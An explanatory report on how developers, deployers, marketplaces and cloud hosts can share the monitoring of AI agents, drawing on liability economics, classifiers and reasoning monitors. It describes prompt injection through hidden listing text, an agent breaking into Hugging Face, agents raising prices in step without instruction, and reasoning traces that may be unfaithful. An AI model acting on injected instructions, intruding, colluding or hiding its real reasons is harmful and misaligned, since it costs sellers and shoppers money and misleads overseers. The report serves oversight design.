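# Dividing the monitoring of AI agents among developers, deployers and platforms

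## Who builds, deploys and hosts an AI agent, and what is there to monitor?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, through software tools or a browser, with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can order phone cases from the cheapest supplier, while a chatbot can only name the supplier. Businesses use agents to buy stock, set prices, answer customers and post online. Several companies usually stand between the person who gives the instruction and the website where the action takes effect. Each sees part of what the agent does and can stop part of it.

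Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus definition, and instead lists common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a user's goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 prominent products, uses a stricter test. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change things in its surroundings and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. The index leaves out tools for a single trade, such as one that only buys and prices stock, so IMDA's looser description suits online commerce better.

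How much there is to monitor depends on an agent's action space and its autonomy. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the action space as the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Autonomy is how independently the agent acts, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale that runs from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous system. The two vary independently, so an agent with access to a company's bank account may need a person to confirm every payment, while one that can only reorder phone cases may run unsupervised all night and repeat a small mistake.

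### How much agents act

The share of "action" tools in agents' tool use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) cites this rise as a reason to build monitoring quickly, but the figure measures something narrower than it seems to.

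Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Human checkers agreed with 81% of a sample of these labels. The 27% and 65% figures for action tools are shares of downloads. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, but people download them far more often than the other types.

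Downloads count installations and don't measure how often an agent then calls the tool. Stein found download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and credited each installation to every tool on the server. The data exclude private tools and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT tools also account for 90% of server downloads, so the headline figure is weak evidence about shops and marketplaces. The number of servers able to execute payments is more relevant to commerce, and it grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

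The upward trend is still clear enough, and general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, drove most of it. This matters for monitoring because an overseer learns very little from a record that an agent used a browser tool. The agent could have filled in a form, bought a pallet of goods or downloaded malware. The risks of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, by contrast, are obvious.

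### The parties in a single sale

For example, a seller of phone accessories on an online marketplace might subscribe to a buying-and-pricing agent from a software vendor. The agent tracks the seller's stock, orders more from wholesale listings on the same marketplace and adjusts the seller's retail prices. The vendor pays an AI laboratory to use its model and rents computers from a cloud company to run the agent.

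The laboratory is the *model developer*, the firm that trains the underlying AI model. The vendor is the *agent developer*, which builds an agent from the model by adding instructions, tools, memory and controls. "Developer" alone covers both firms where the difference does not matter. The seller is the *deployer*, the firm or person that puts the agent to work and decides its task, access and limits. The marketplace is the *platform*, the site or service on which the agent acts. The cloud company is the *cloud host*, whose computers run the agent.

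Other writers use these words for different firms, and "platform" causes the most confusion. IMDA lists "platform providers" among the suppliers of an agent, whereas *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses "host platform" for the site that the agent visits. The marketplace and the cloud company hold quite different evidence, because the marketplace receives the order but knows nothing about the machine that sent it, while the cloud company runs that machine but has no reason to know that the order exists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also uses "deployer" differently, to mean the organisation that adapts a model for a particular use, which here would be the vendor rather than the seller.

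Three failures of this agent serve as test cases. In the *ordering error*, it orders far too much stock. IMDA describes a nearly identical failure, in which the model hallucinates an inventory figure and later steps reorder stock based on it. Every order is genuine, and the seller bears the loss.

In the *hijacked purchase*, a fraudster hides instructions in a wholesale listing, in text that human shoppers cannot see, and the agent follows them and buys from the fraudster. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity. One of them meant that content on a malicious web page could work as a command.

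In the *parallel price rise*, the agent's prices climb in step with those of rival agents, although nobody has told any of them to collude. IMDA also gives this example, and notes that researchers have studied the behaviour in older pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents that use language models. The victims are shoppers, who have no contract with the vendor or the laboratory and may never learn that an agent set the price.

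### From instruction to completed order

An agent repeatedly gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. The software that runs this loop and carries out the tool calls is called the *harness*. An ordinary order for phone cases might go as follows.

1. The seller tells the agent to keep four weeks of stock and to spend no more than a set sum. The seller has already given it access to a marketplace account and a means of payment.
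2. The vendor's harness, on the cloud company's machine, adds standing instructions, a memory of past sales and a list of available tools, and sends all of this as text to the laboratory's model.
3. The model returns text that names a tool, first to read the stock count and then to search the wholesale listings. The harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. The marketplace logs the requests for its pages. If a listing contains hidden instructions, they reach the model at this point.
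4. The model returns an order for 400 cases from a particular supplier. The harness checks it against any limits that the vendor and the seller have set, perhaps waits for the seller's approval, and submits it.
5. The marketplace charges the seller and notifies the supplier. A confirmation travels back through the harness to the model, and the loop ends or begins again.

Each step leaves a trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how these traces are split between the company that serves the model, the agent's operator and the site the agent affects. The table applies this description to the marketplace.

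| Party | Records it holds | What those records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (model developer) | Text sent to the model and text returned, with the time, session and account | What the tools did afterwards; the seller's identity, if the account is the vendor's |
| Software vendor (agent developer) | Standing instructions, tool calls and results, memory, limits, the seller's subscription | The model's inner workings; the settings of rival agents |
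| Seller (deployer) | The instruction, the access granted, bank statements, the goods in the storeroom | What the agent read and why it chose an order, unless the vendor shows it |
| Marketplace (platform) | Page requests, listings, orders, payments, every seller's prices | The instruction behind an order; the model and vendor involved; often, whether an agent acted at all |
| Cloud company (cloud host) | The vendor's account, the machines in use, the volume of traffic | What the job is for |

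The entries for the laboratory and the marketplace are based on Chocron and colleagues, who assume that the model's supplier keeps logs for a limited time. They treat the builder and the user of an agent as one operator, so the division between vendor and seller is an inference from the example. The entry for the cloud company is also an inference from the example.

The vendor sees more of a single order than anyone else, because every message passes through its harness. But it cannot count the boxes in the storeroom, or tell from its own logs whether a price rise is part of a wider pattern. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar difficulty at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Even if the bank paid for complete logging, the data would still be spread across organisations that do not share it.

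The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that after a harmful act, investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. For the phone cases, the marketplace can trace the order to the seller's account, but it can't identify the system that placed it. The laboratory can find the model session if someone tells it where to look. The *delegation chain*, the record of who authorised whom from the person through each agent to the final action, exists only in pieces.

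### Seeing a harm and stopping it

*Monitoring* means collecting and examining information about an agent's actions, as they happen or afterwards. *Control* means any way of preventing, pausing, stopping or reversing those actions. A party can monitor an agent without being able to control it, and the reverse is also possible.

The laboratory could halt the agent within minutes by cutting off the vendor's account, but this would also halt the agents of all the vendor's other customers. The laboratory does not know how many cases the seller needs, so an order for 4,000 looks much like an order for 400 in its logs. A shopper who follows prices closely may notice the parallel price rise but can only respond by buying elsewhere. The seller recognises the ordering error as soon as the lorry arrives, but by then the supplier has already shipped the goods. IMDA counts entering into a contract or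 a sale among the actions that are hard to undo, so much of the control over a purchasing agent has to come before the purchase.

Controlling one's own systems is also different from controlling the agent. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but only OpenAI could shut down the agent. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. As Chocron and colleagues point out, the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

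### OpenAI's white paper of 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023), an early statement of the problem, names three primary parties. The model developer trains the model. The "system deployer", which is the agent developer in the terms above, builds and operates the larger system around the model. The "user", which corresponds to the deployer, starts the agent and gives it a goal.

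In their example, a user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model. The system deployer could have required explicit approval for every action. The user could have declined to let a system with known faults make purchases, and the airline could have required a human to consent to the sale. Since each of the four might have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented it.

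The airline is the platform in this example, but it is not one of the three primary parties. Platforms and the "compute provider", the paper's term for the cloud host, have smaller roles. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a data-centre operator should be able to shut an agent down as a second line of defence. To do so, it would need to know roughly which agents it is running, which would reduce privacy somewhat. The cloud company in the marketplace example can shut the agent down but cannot see what it is doing.

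The ordering error resembles the paper's plane ticket example, but the other two failures fit the paper less well. It proposes seven practices, including automatic monitoring, identifiers for agents and reliable shutdown, and says that none of them covers security against hijackers. It discusses harm from many agents at once separately, under indirect effects, which it expects to need further measures. The paper also does not divide the duties. It asks that at least one person or organisation be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but does not say which one. OpenAI has a stake in the answer as a model developer, though the paper does assign developers a share of the work.

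### Merged and scattered roles

One firm often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the agent and runs it in a hosted virtual computer, so Staufer and colleagues describe the company as able to coordinate safety from the model to deployment. Only the customer and the websites the agent visits are separate from OpenAI. If the marketplace offered sellers its own pricing agent, one company would hold the order, the instruction and every competitor's price. That would make detection easier and give the company a good deal of power over its sellers.

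HubSpot's Breeze agents are an example of the more divided arrangement. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the system for building agents, and business customers fill in templates to create their own. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents, and those customers have no way to inspect the model. An agent may also have more components. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists plug-ins, stores of retrieved information and subordinate agents from various contributors. It also lists the framework for the *orchestration layer*, the software that assigns work to several agents and passes results between them.

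Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, divide the roles differently. If the vendor uses such a model through a company that serves it online, that company keeps the log of model calls, and the laboratory that trained the model sees none of them. If the vendor runs the model on its own machines, no outside party logs the calls, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method of tracing agents. Open-source agent software has a similar effect at the layer above the model. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people install themselves and reach through chat applications such as Telegram, was released with limited security controls, and IMDA's advice on using it safely leaves it to the organisation that installs it to tighten the settings.

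Such scattering was still the exception among leading products at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three laboratories held model logs for most of the prominent agents. However, the index is weighted towards large companies, and a seller with some technical skill can run a downloaded model with open-source agent software on their own computer. The marketplace would then be the only other party with any record of what the agent did.

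## What should decide which party has to monitor?

More monitoring prevents more harm, but beyond some point the extra monitoring costs more than the harm it prevents. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) takes the goal to be the lowest sum of the cost of care and the expected losses from accidents. In its example, an accident costs 100. With no care, the probability of an accident is 15%, for an expected loss of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the probability to 8%, but the total rises to 14 because the additional care costs 3 and reduces expected losses by only 2.

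A person who checked every order a buying agent placed for phone cases would catch nearly every mistake, but would remove most of the reason for having the agent. The task is to find the combination of monitors with the lowest total cost, and a rule that gives each firm a reason to do its part.

Most of the theory about which party should monitor is decades older than AI agents and comes from law and economics, which studies legal rules as incentives. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies this theory to developers and deployers and concludes that AI largely resembles traditional products. He expects new difficulties mainly with very complex systems and systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders.

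### The cheapest cost avoider

One long-standing rule puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, developed the idea in the 1970s, and American courts regularly cite him for it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, explain that the rule is appealing because the right party takes care and nobody pays for precautions by the wrong party or by both.

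The rule works well for the ordering error. The seller knows how many phone cases the storeroom holds and can cap order sizes in a minute, while the laboratory would have to learn the stock needs of every business that uses its model. If the vendor's software has no setting for a cap, the vendor becomes the cheapest avoider, because it could add the setting for all its customers at once.

The hijacked purchase is a harder case. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident entirely by taking a fixed amount of care, and no party can do that here. The marketplace can scan listings for hidden text, the vendor can build the harness to treat text from web pages as untrusted, and the seller can insist on approving new suppliers. Each of these measures will miss some attacks, so a rule that excuses all but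 one party lets through attacks that the others would have caught.

The parties also have to know in advance which of them can monitor at the lowest cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa give the example of two bystanders on opposite banks of a river in which someone is drowning. If neither knows the other's cost of acting, neither can predict which of them a court would blame, and each is tempted to wait. They call this a "tragedy of common safety", because one party pays for the precaution while both become less likely to face a claim. A vendor and a seller can settle this in their contract, but a laboratory and a marketplace may have no contract and may not know that they are dealing with the same agent.

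### Care by more than one party

Shavell also considers cases where both parties should take care. Let *x* be the injurer's spending on care, *y* the victim's, *p(x, y)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm. The best outcome minimises *x + y + p(x, y)h*. If the injurer must pay for every accident, the victim takes no care, because compensation covers every loss. A vendor that refunded every bad order would give its customers no reason to set spending limits.

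The remedy is a standard of due care, with the vendor liable only if it falls below that standard. The vendor then meets the standard to avoid liability. The seller bears any remaining loss, so it takes proper care too. To set the standard, a court must know how each party's precautions change the risk, given what the other party does.

Such standards control how carefully a firm acts but not how much it does. A firm that has met its standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does more of the activity than it should. For example, a seller that has met every requirement has no reason to hold back from running its agent all night across ten times as many products. Platforms have a similar incentive to expand. In Hua and Spier (2023), *Platform Liability Rules*, more consumers bring a platform more revenue from advertising or data but also increase the social harm.

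### A model with three monitors

A simple model gives a value to each party's monitoring. Let *H* be the harm from an attack that nobody stops, and let *pᵢ* be the probability that party *i* catches the attack in time. If the parties' failures are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the probability that everyone misses is the product of the separate probabilities of missing:

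*Expected loss = H × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)*

All the figures that follow are assumed. The deployer is a large retailer, and once a year a fraudster tries to hijack a purchase worth $1,000,000. The developer (laboratory and vendor together) catches 30% of such attacks, the deployer 50% and the platform 60%. The expected loss is $1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or $140,000 a year. A party's monitoring is worth the amount by which the expected loss would rise without it.

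| Party | Catch rate | Expected loss without its monitoring | Value of its monitoring | Its own gain if it bears one third of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.3 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Deployer | 0.5 | $280,000 | $140,000 | about $47,000 |
| Platform | 0.6 | $350,000 | $210,000 | $70,000 |

Suppose that the platform's monitoring costs $100,000 a year and averts $210,000 of expected loss, so it is well worth having. A platform that bears one third of losses gains only $70,000 from the monitoring and will not pay for it. A platform that bears none of the losses gains nothing, apart from any benefit to its reputation.

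The value of one party's monitoring also depends on what the others do. If the platform were the only monitor, it would avert $600,000 rather than $210,000. The right duty for a platform therefore changes as developers improve their models and deployers tighten their limits.

### Why sharing the loss fails

Changing how the loss is shared doesn't solve the problem. Each party acts correctly only if it bears all of any loss that its own monitoring would have averted, and three parties can't each bear all of the same loss if their payments have to add up to that loss. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) contains the general proof, and Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets it out step by step.

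In Holmström's setting, several people produce something together, and a fixed rule divides the result among them. They can observe the total result but not each other's effort. Suppose everyone is working exactly as hard as they should, and then one member slacks off enough to reduce the result by $1. From that starting point, the effort saved is also worth about $1 to the slacker, so only a pay cut of at least $1 would deter them. Since nobody knows who slacked, the rule must cut everyone's pay by $1. In a team of three, total pay must fall by $3, but there is only $1 less to share out, so a rule that always divides the whole result can't make the necessary cuts.

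The solution is to "break the budget", as Border calls it. Every member receives a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, and the members do not share any money left over. The equivalent for AI agents would be to charge the developer, the deployer and the platform the full loss each. They would then pay $3,000,000 in total for a $1,000,000 fraud, and most of it would go to the state. All three would have a strong reason to hide the fraud, and a small vendor could not pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that the remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk.

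Holmström's result depends on nobody being able to see individual effort. Where logs show what each firm did, each firm can be judged on its own conduct. This is a reason to require logs even from a party that rarely catches problems itself.

### A defined duty

Suppose instead that the law requires the platform to screen its listings for hidden instructions, and makes it bear the whole loss if it doesn't. Screening costs the platform $100,000, plus about $47,000 if it still bears a third of the remaining losses. Not screening costs it an expected $350,000, so it will now screen.

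Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reach a similar conclusion about fines. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct applies whether or not any harm follows, so a party can't escape it by relying on someone else's care. They admit that they describe an ideal regulator and leave out problems such as capture by industry. They also consider letting a party that takes precautions recover the cost, since the other party benefits too. A marketplace could similarly charge sellers a fee for screening.

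Courts, however, cannot observe catch rates. Attacks that a platform stops do not lead to lawsuits, so a court hearing a case about a hijacked purchase sees only a single miss, and a platform that catches 60% of attacks looks the same as one that catches 10%. Shavell notes that a standard of care cannot include anything a court cannot observe, so firms tend to neglect it. A workable duty would have to name steps that a court can check, such as scanning listings for invisible text or requiring approval for a first order from a new supplier. But attackers change their methods, and a firm can keep performing the listed steps long after they have stopped working.

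A regulator could check the firms in advance instead. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether the firms or the authority know more about the risk
- whether the firms could pay for the harm
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Firms probably know more about their agents than any regulator does, which favours liability. The parallel price rise favours regulation, because each shopper loses a few pence and never learns why. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that both regulators and courts sometimes misjudge which precautions are worthwhile, and find that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each is.

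Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk properly by itself and that using both is generally better. Shavell (2012) shows that negligence is cheaper to enforce than regulation, and leaves room for a more detailed examination, because a court examines a firm's care only after harm has occurred. For agents, this suggests that a regulator should check a short list of basic duties in advance, and that courts should look more closely at each firm's conduct after a serious loss.

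### When monitors miss the same attacks

The $140,000 figure depends on failures being independent, which may be too optimistic. If the platform misses only attacks that the deployer also misses, the probability that both miss is 0.4 rather than 0.5 × 0.4, and the expected loss doubles to $280,000. If the platform instead catches everything the deployer misses, the expected loss is zero. The same catch rates can therefore produce an expected loss anywhere from zero to $280,000, even if the developer's failures are independent of the deployer's and the platform's.

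In the bad case, the deployer's monitoring adds nothing when the platform also monitors, because the loss is $280,000 either way. The platform's monitoring reduces the loss by only $70,000 beyond what the deployer already achieves, which is less than its cost of $100,000. The two have become substitutes, so the logic of the cheapest cost avoider applies again and only one of them should monitor. With these figures, it should be the platform if the deployer's checks cost more than $30,000.

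Two firms that run the same detection software on the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. They should make fewer of the same mistakes if they examine different evidence. For example, the platform could scan the listing's code for text that shoppers cannot see, while the retailer checks whether the supplier is new and the price unusual. The retailer's check could still catch an attacker who evades the scan. Requiring both firms to run "appropriate monitoring" may therefore add little to requiring it of one, unless the rule specifies what each should examine.

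### Firms that cannot pay

Penalties have little effect on a firm that cannot pay them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The firm takes too little care and may enter a business it should stay out of.

Suppose a vendor with assets of $100,000 does all the developer's monitoring and is liable for the whole loss. The monitoring is worth $60,000 to all parties combined, but it reduces the vendor's expected payment only from $20,000 to $14,000, so the vendor will spend at most $6,000 on it.

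A defined duty gives a platform with few assets more reason to screen. If the platform is liable for every loss whatever it does, screening cuts its probability of paying from 35% to 14%, and the $100,000 cost is worthwhile only if the platform has at least about $480,000 to lose. If it is liable only when it fails to screen, screening cuts that probability from 35% to zero, and assets of about $290,000 are enough. Shavell proves more generally that some firms too poor to take proper care under strict liability will do so under negligence, because care then frees them from liability altogether.

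He also discusses several remedies, each with a drawback. Compulsory insurance works if insurers can see how careful a firm is and price its policy to match. If they cannot, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could cover the average loss but not the worst one, and in this market that would include many start-ups. Another remedy extends liability to other parties that have assets at stake and can control the firm's actions. Control matters because a cloud company may have enough money to pay for a hijacked purchase but no way to recognise one.

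When some of the parties are poor, it also matters which of them a regulator penalises. Pommey (2026) studies a principal that hires an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI) to take precautions on its behalf. Pommey shows that when the two may be unable to pay, the division of penalties between them matters, and the best policy can be to put the entire penalty on the principal. This departs from the standard result that the division makes no difference because the two can adjust their contract. A retailer that relies on a small vendor's safety controls is in a similar position to the principal.

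### Platforms as gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a party that can prevent another's wrongdoing by withholding access or a service. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold such parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and brokers play a similar role in financial markets. He treats this liability mostly as a supplement to penalties on the wrongdoer, and argues that it raises the same problems of practicality and cost as any other form of enforcement.

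This implies three conditions for making a gatekeeper monitor agents. The wrongdoer must be out of reach of ordinary penalties, as an anonymous fraudster usually is. The wrongdoer must also need the gatekeeper, because a marketplace that removes a malicious listing achieves less if the agent also shops on five other sites. The gatekeeper must also be able to recognise the wrong at a reasonable cost. The hijacked purchase can meet all three conditions. The parallel price rise fits them less easily, because each seller's price may look normal on its own and there may be no wrongdoer to shut out.

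*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that brings users together with firms, some safe and some harmful. Platform liability is unnecessary if the firms are liable and can pay for all the harm they do. If they can't, making the platform liable for the unpaid remainder leads it to raise the price it charges for each interaction, which drives away harmful firms, and to spend more on finding and blocking them. The best level of platform liability depends on whether users consent to the interaction, how far they take the harm into account, and whether others can observe the platform's auditing.

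In the hijacked purchase, the harmful firm is the fraudster, who will have disappeared with the money. The retailer consented to use the marketplace but not to this purchase, and the agent placed the order on the fraudster's instructions. A human shopper has some protection that a hijacked agent lacks, because a person who distrusts a listing can leave the page. On this reading, the case for platform liability is stronger for agents than for people, though the model was not built for agents.

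A platform might monitor even without liability. Lefouili and Madio's *The economics of platform liability* (2022) begins with platforms' existing incentives to stop misconduct. A marketplace full of fraud loses customers, but earning a commission on every sale weakens its incentive to stop the fraud. Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) argues that economics does not justify a broad shield from liability, because platforms can profit from bad actors and now have automated tools to monitor them.

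The main objection to gatekeepers is that they block too much. Suppose that a fraudulent order costs the buyer $1,000, while a genuine one is worth $200 to the buyer, supplier and platform together, including the platform's $50 commission. Blocking an order is best overall when the probability of fraud is above about 17%. A platform that must repay the $1,000 will block at about 5%, because it bears all of the loss and gets only a quarter of the benefit. Platforms could block orders placed by agents most often, since refusing every unfamiliar agent is cheaper than telling good ones from bad. A platform with no liability would block too little, letting every order through.

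Gatekeeping also gives private firms power over others. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes companies that must reserve the right to inspect third parties and punish violations, and warns that a poorly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If a dominant marketplace wrongly bars a seller's agent, the seller may have nowhere else to sell. A firm that is required to block agents should therefore also have to explain its decisions and offer a way to appeal them, though both requirements make monitoring more expensive.

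### Five tests for assigning a duty

The theory gives five tests for deciding whether a party should have a duty to monitor. The table applies them to the hijacked purchase.

| Test | Question | Answer for the hijacked purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the party tell the harmful action from ordinary ones in time? | The marketplace can inspect the listing; the vendor can inspect what the model read |
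| Ability to act | Can it stop this action without stopping many others? | The marketplace can remove the listing; the vendor and the retailer can hold the order |
| Cost | Does its monitoring avert more loss than it costs, counting good trades blocked? | Under the assumed figures, the marketplace's does, unless it misses the same attacks as the retailer |
| Incentive | Would it monitor enough without a duty? | The retailer bears the loss and has the most reason to; the marketplace has less |
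| Ability to pay | Could it pay if it breached the duty? | The marketplace and the retailer probably could; a small vendor could not |

The tests often conflict. The vendor can see a single order most clearly but may be the party least able to pay. The laboratory may have plenty of money, but it can stop the agent only by blunt means. A seller has a strong incentive to prevent an ordering error but almost none to prevent a price rise that it profits from.

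Where these criteria conflict, information and ability to act should come first, because a penalty cannot enable a cloud company to recognise a fraudulent order. The law can more easily change a party's incentive, by defining a duty, or its ability to pay, by requiring insurance. Another firm can sometimes fill gaps in a party's information by sharing what it sees, but that also costs money. Among the parties that could do the monitoring, the choice should then depend on cost.

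The parallel price rise remains the hardest case under these tests. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in the treatment. The shoppers are in the patient's position. The marketplace is the obvious monitor because it can see every seller's prices, but it may earn more when prices rise if it charges a percentage of each sale. Even if it wanted to act, it would have to decide which of many prices to stop when each is ordinary on its own.

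## What can developers see and stop?

A model developer can shape an agent's behaviour by training the model, and can check the text each time the agent calls the model. An agent developer usually has no control over the training, but it writes the software that turns the model's text into orders and payments. In the marketplace example, the laboratory could train its model to question a strange order, while the vendor could make the order impossible to submit.

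### Training the model to refuse or to ask

Developers publish usage policies, which state what customers may not do with a model, and train the model to refuse requests that break them. Refusal works best when the request reveals the harm. A request for a fake police letter is suspicious in almost any setting, but an order for too many phone cases looks like an ordinary purchase.

A model that stops to ask can catch some mistakes that refusal cannot. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before an action, while 35% were to offer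 the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, manage files and run commands, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. The ordering error is especially hard to catch by relying on the model to ask, because if it has hallucinated a low stock figure, nothing about the task looks ambiguous.

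### How a two-stage classifier works

A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a forbidden use. Anthropic trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%.

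*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute by checking all traffic lightly and examining only a small part of it closely.

1. While the model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to produce a score for harmful content.
2. The system averages the score over recent words, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.
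3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a full classifier, a small language model that reads the user's text and the reply together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the full classifier, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

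The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A simple formula shows where the savings come from. Let *c* be the cost of the cheap check as a fraction of the cost of the full classifier, and *f* the share of traffic that the cheap check escalates. Compared with running the full classifier on everything, the cost is then

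*Relative cost = c + f*

An intermediate version used a small language model for the first check. This model used about a third of the full classifier's compute and escalated roughly 10% of traffic, so the relative compute was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. With the probe, *c* is close to zero and *f* is 0.055, so the relative compute falls to about an eighth of that. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

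| System | Extra computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Full classifier on every exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then full classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Srikumar and Nguyen cite a fall in the extra computing that classifiers require, from 23% to about 1%, and Anthropic's publications support this with some qualifications. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the extra computing from the length of 1,000 real exchanges. The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the new system and applies to traffic on one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The technical paper gives relative figures, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, close to the announced figure. The match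 is only approximate, because the paper's "last generation" system refused 0.073% of traffic, while the original refused 0.38%. The percentage would probably be higher for a vendor using a cheaper model, since the full classifier would be larger relative to that model.

Anthropic trained and tested this system only on content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but this is no evidence that a similar classifier would catch a hijacked purchase. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but whether an order for phone cases is fraudulent depends on what the seller wanted, which the text of the order may not show.

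The two-stage design could still carry over to other harms, and other laboratories use it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same approach for Google's models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI runs a fast topic filter before a costlier check. Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because their errors were more independent of each other. A single firm can therefore get some of the benefit of independent monitors if its checks use different evidence.

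### Reviewing the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this chain-of-thought reasoning and notes that people or software can review it. In the hijacked purchase, the reasoning might mention an instruction that the seller never gave, and a monitor could block the order before the harness submits it. In the parallel price rise, the reasoning might mention avoiding a price war, a motive nobody could learn from the prices alone.

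However, the model's written steps in these records may be unfaithful or leave out what actually led to the action. Suspicious passages are still a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A monitor should also compare the reasoning with the tool calls and the original instruction.

Access to agents' reasoning also varies. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in their index show users detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six show only a summary of the reasoning.

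### Patterns across customers

An AI developer can compare requests from thousands of customers, which no single vendor or seller can do. OpenAI's threat reports show how this works for scams and propaganda. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a case from the February report, in which one business customer and the users of a group of ChatGPT accounts ran a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. They used the models to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and workers, and write internal reports with a projected payout for each victim.

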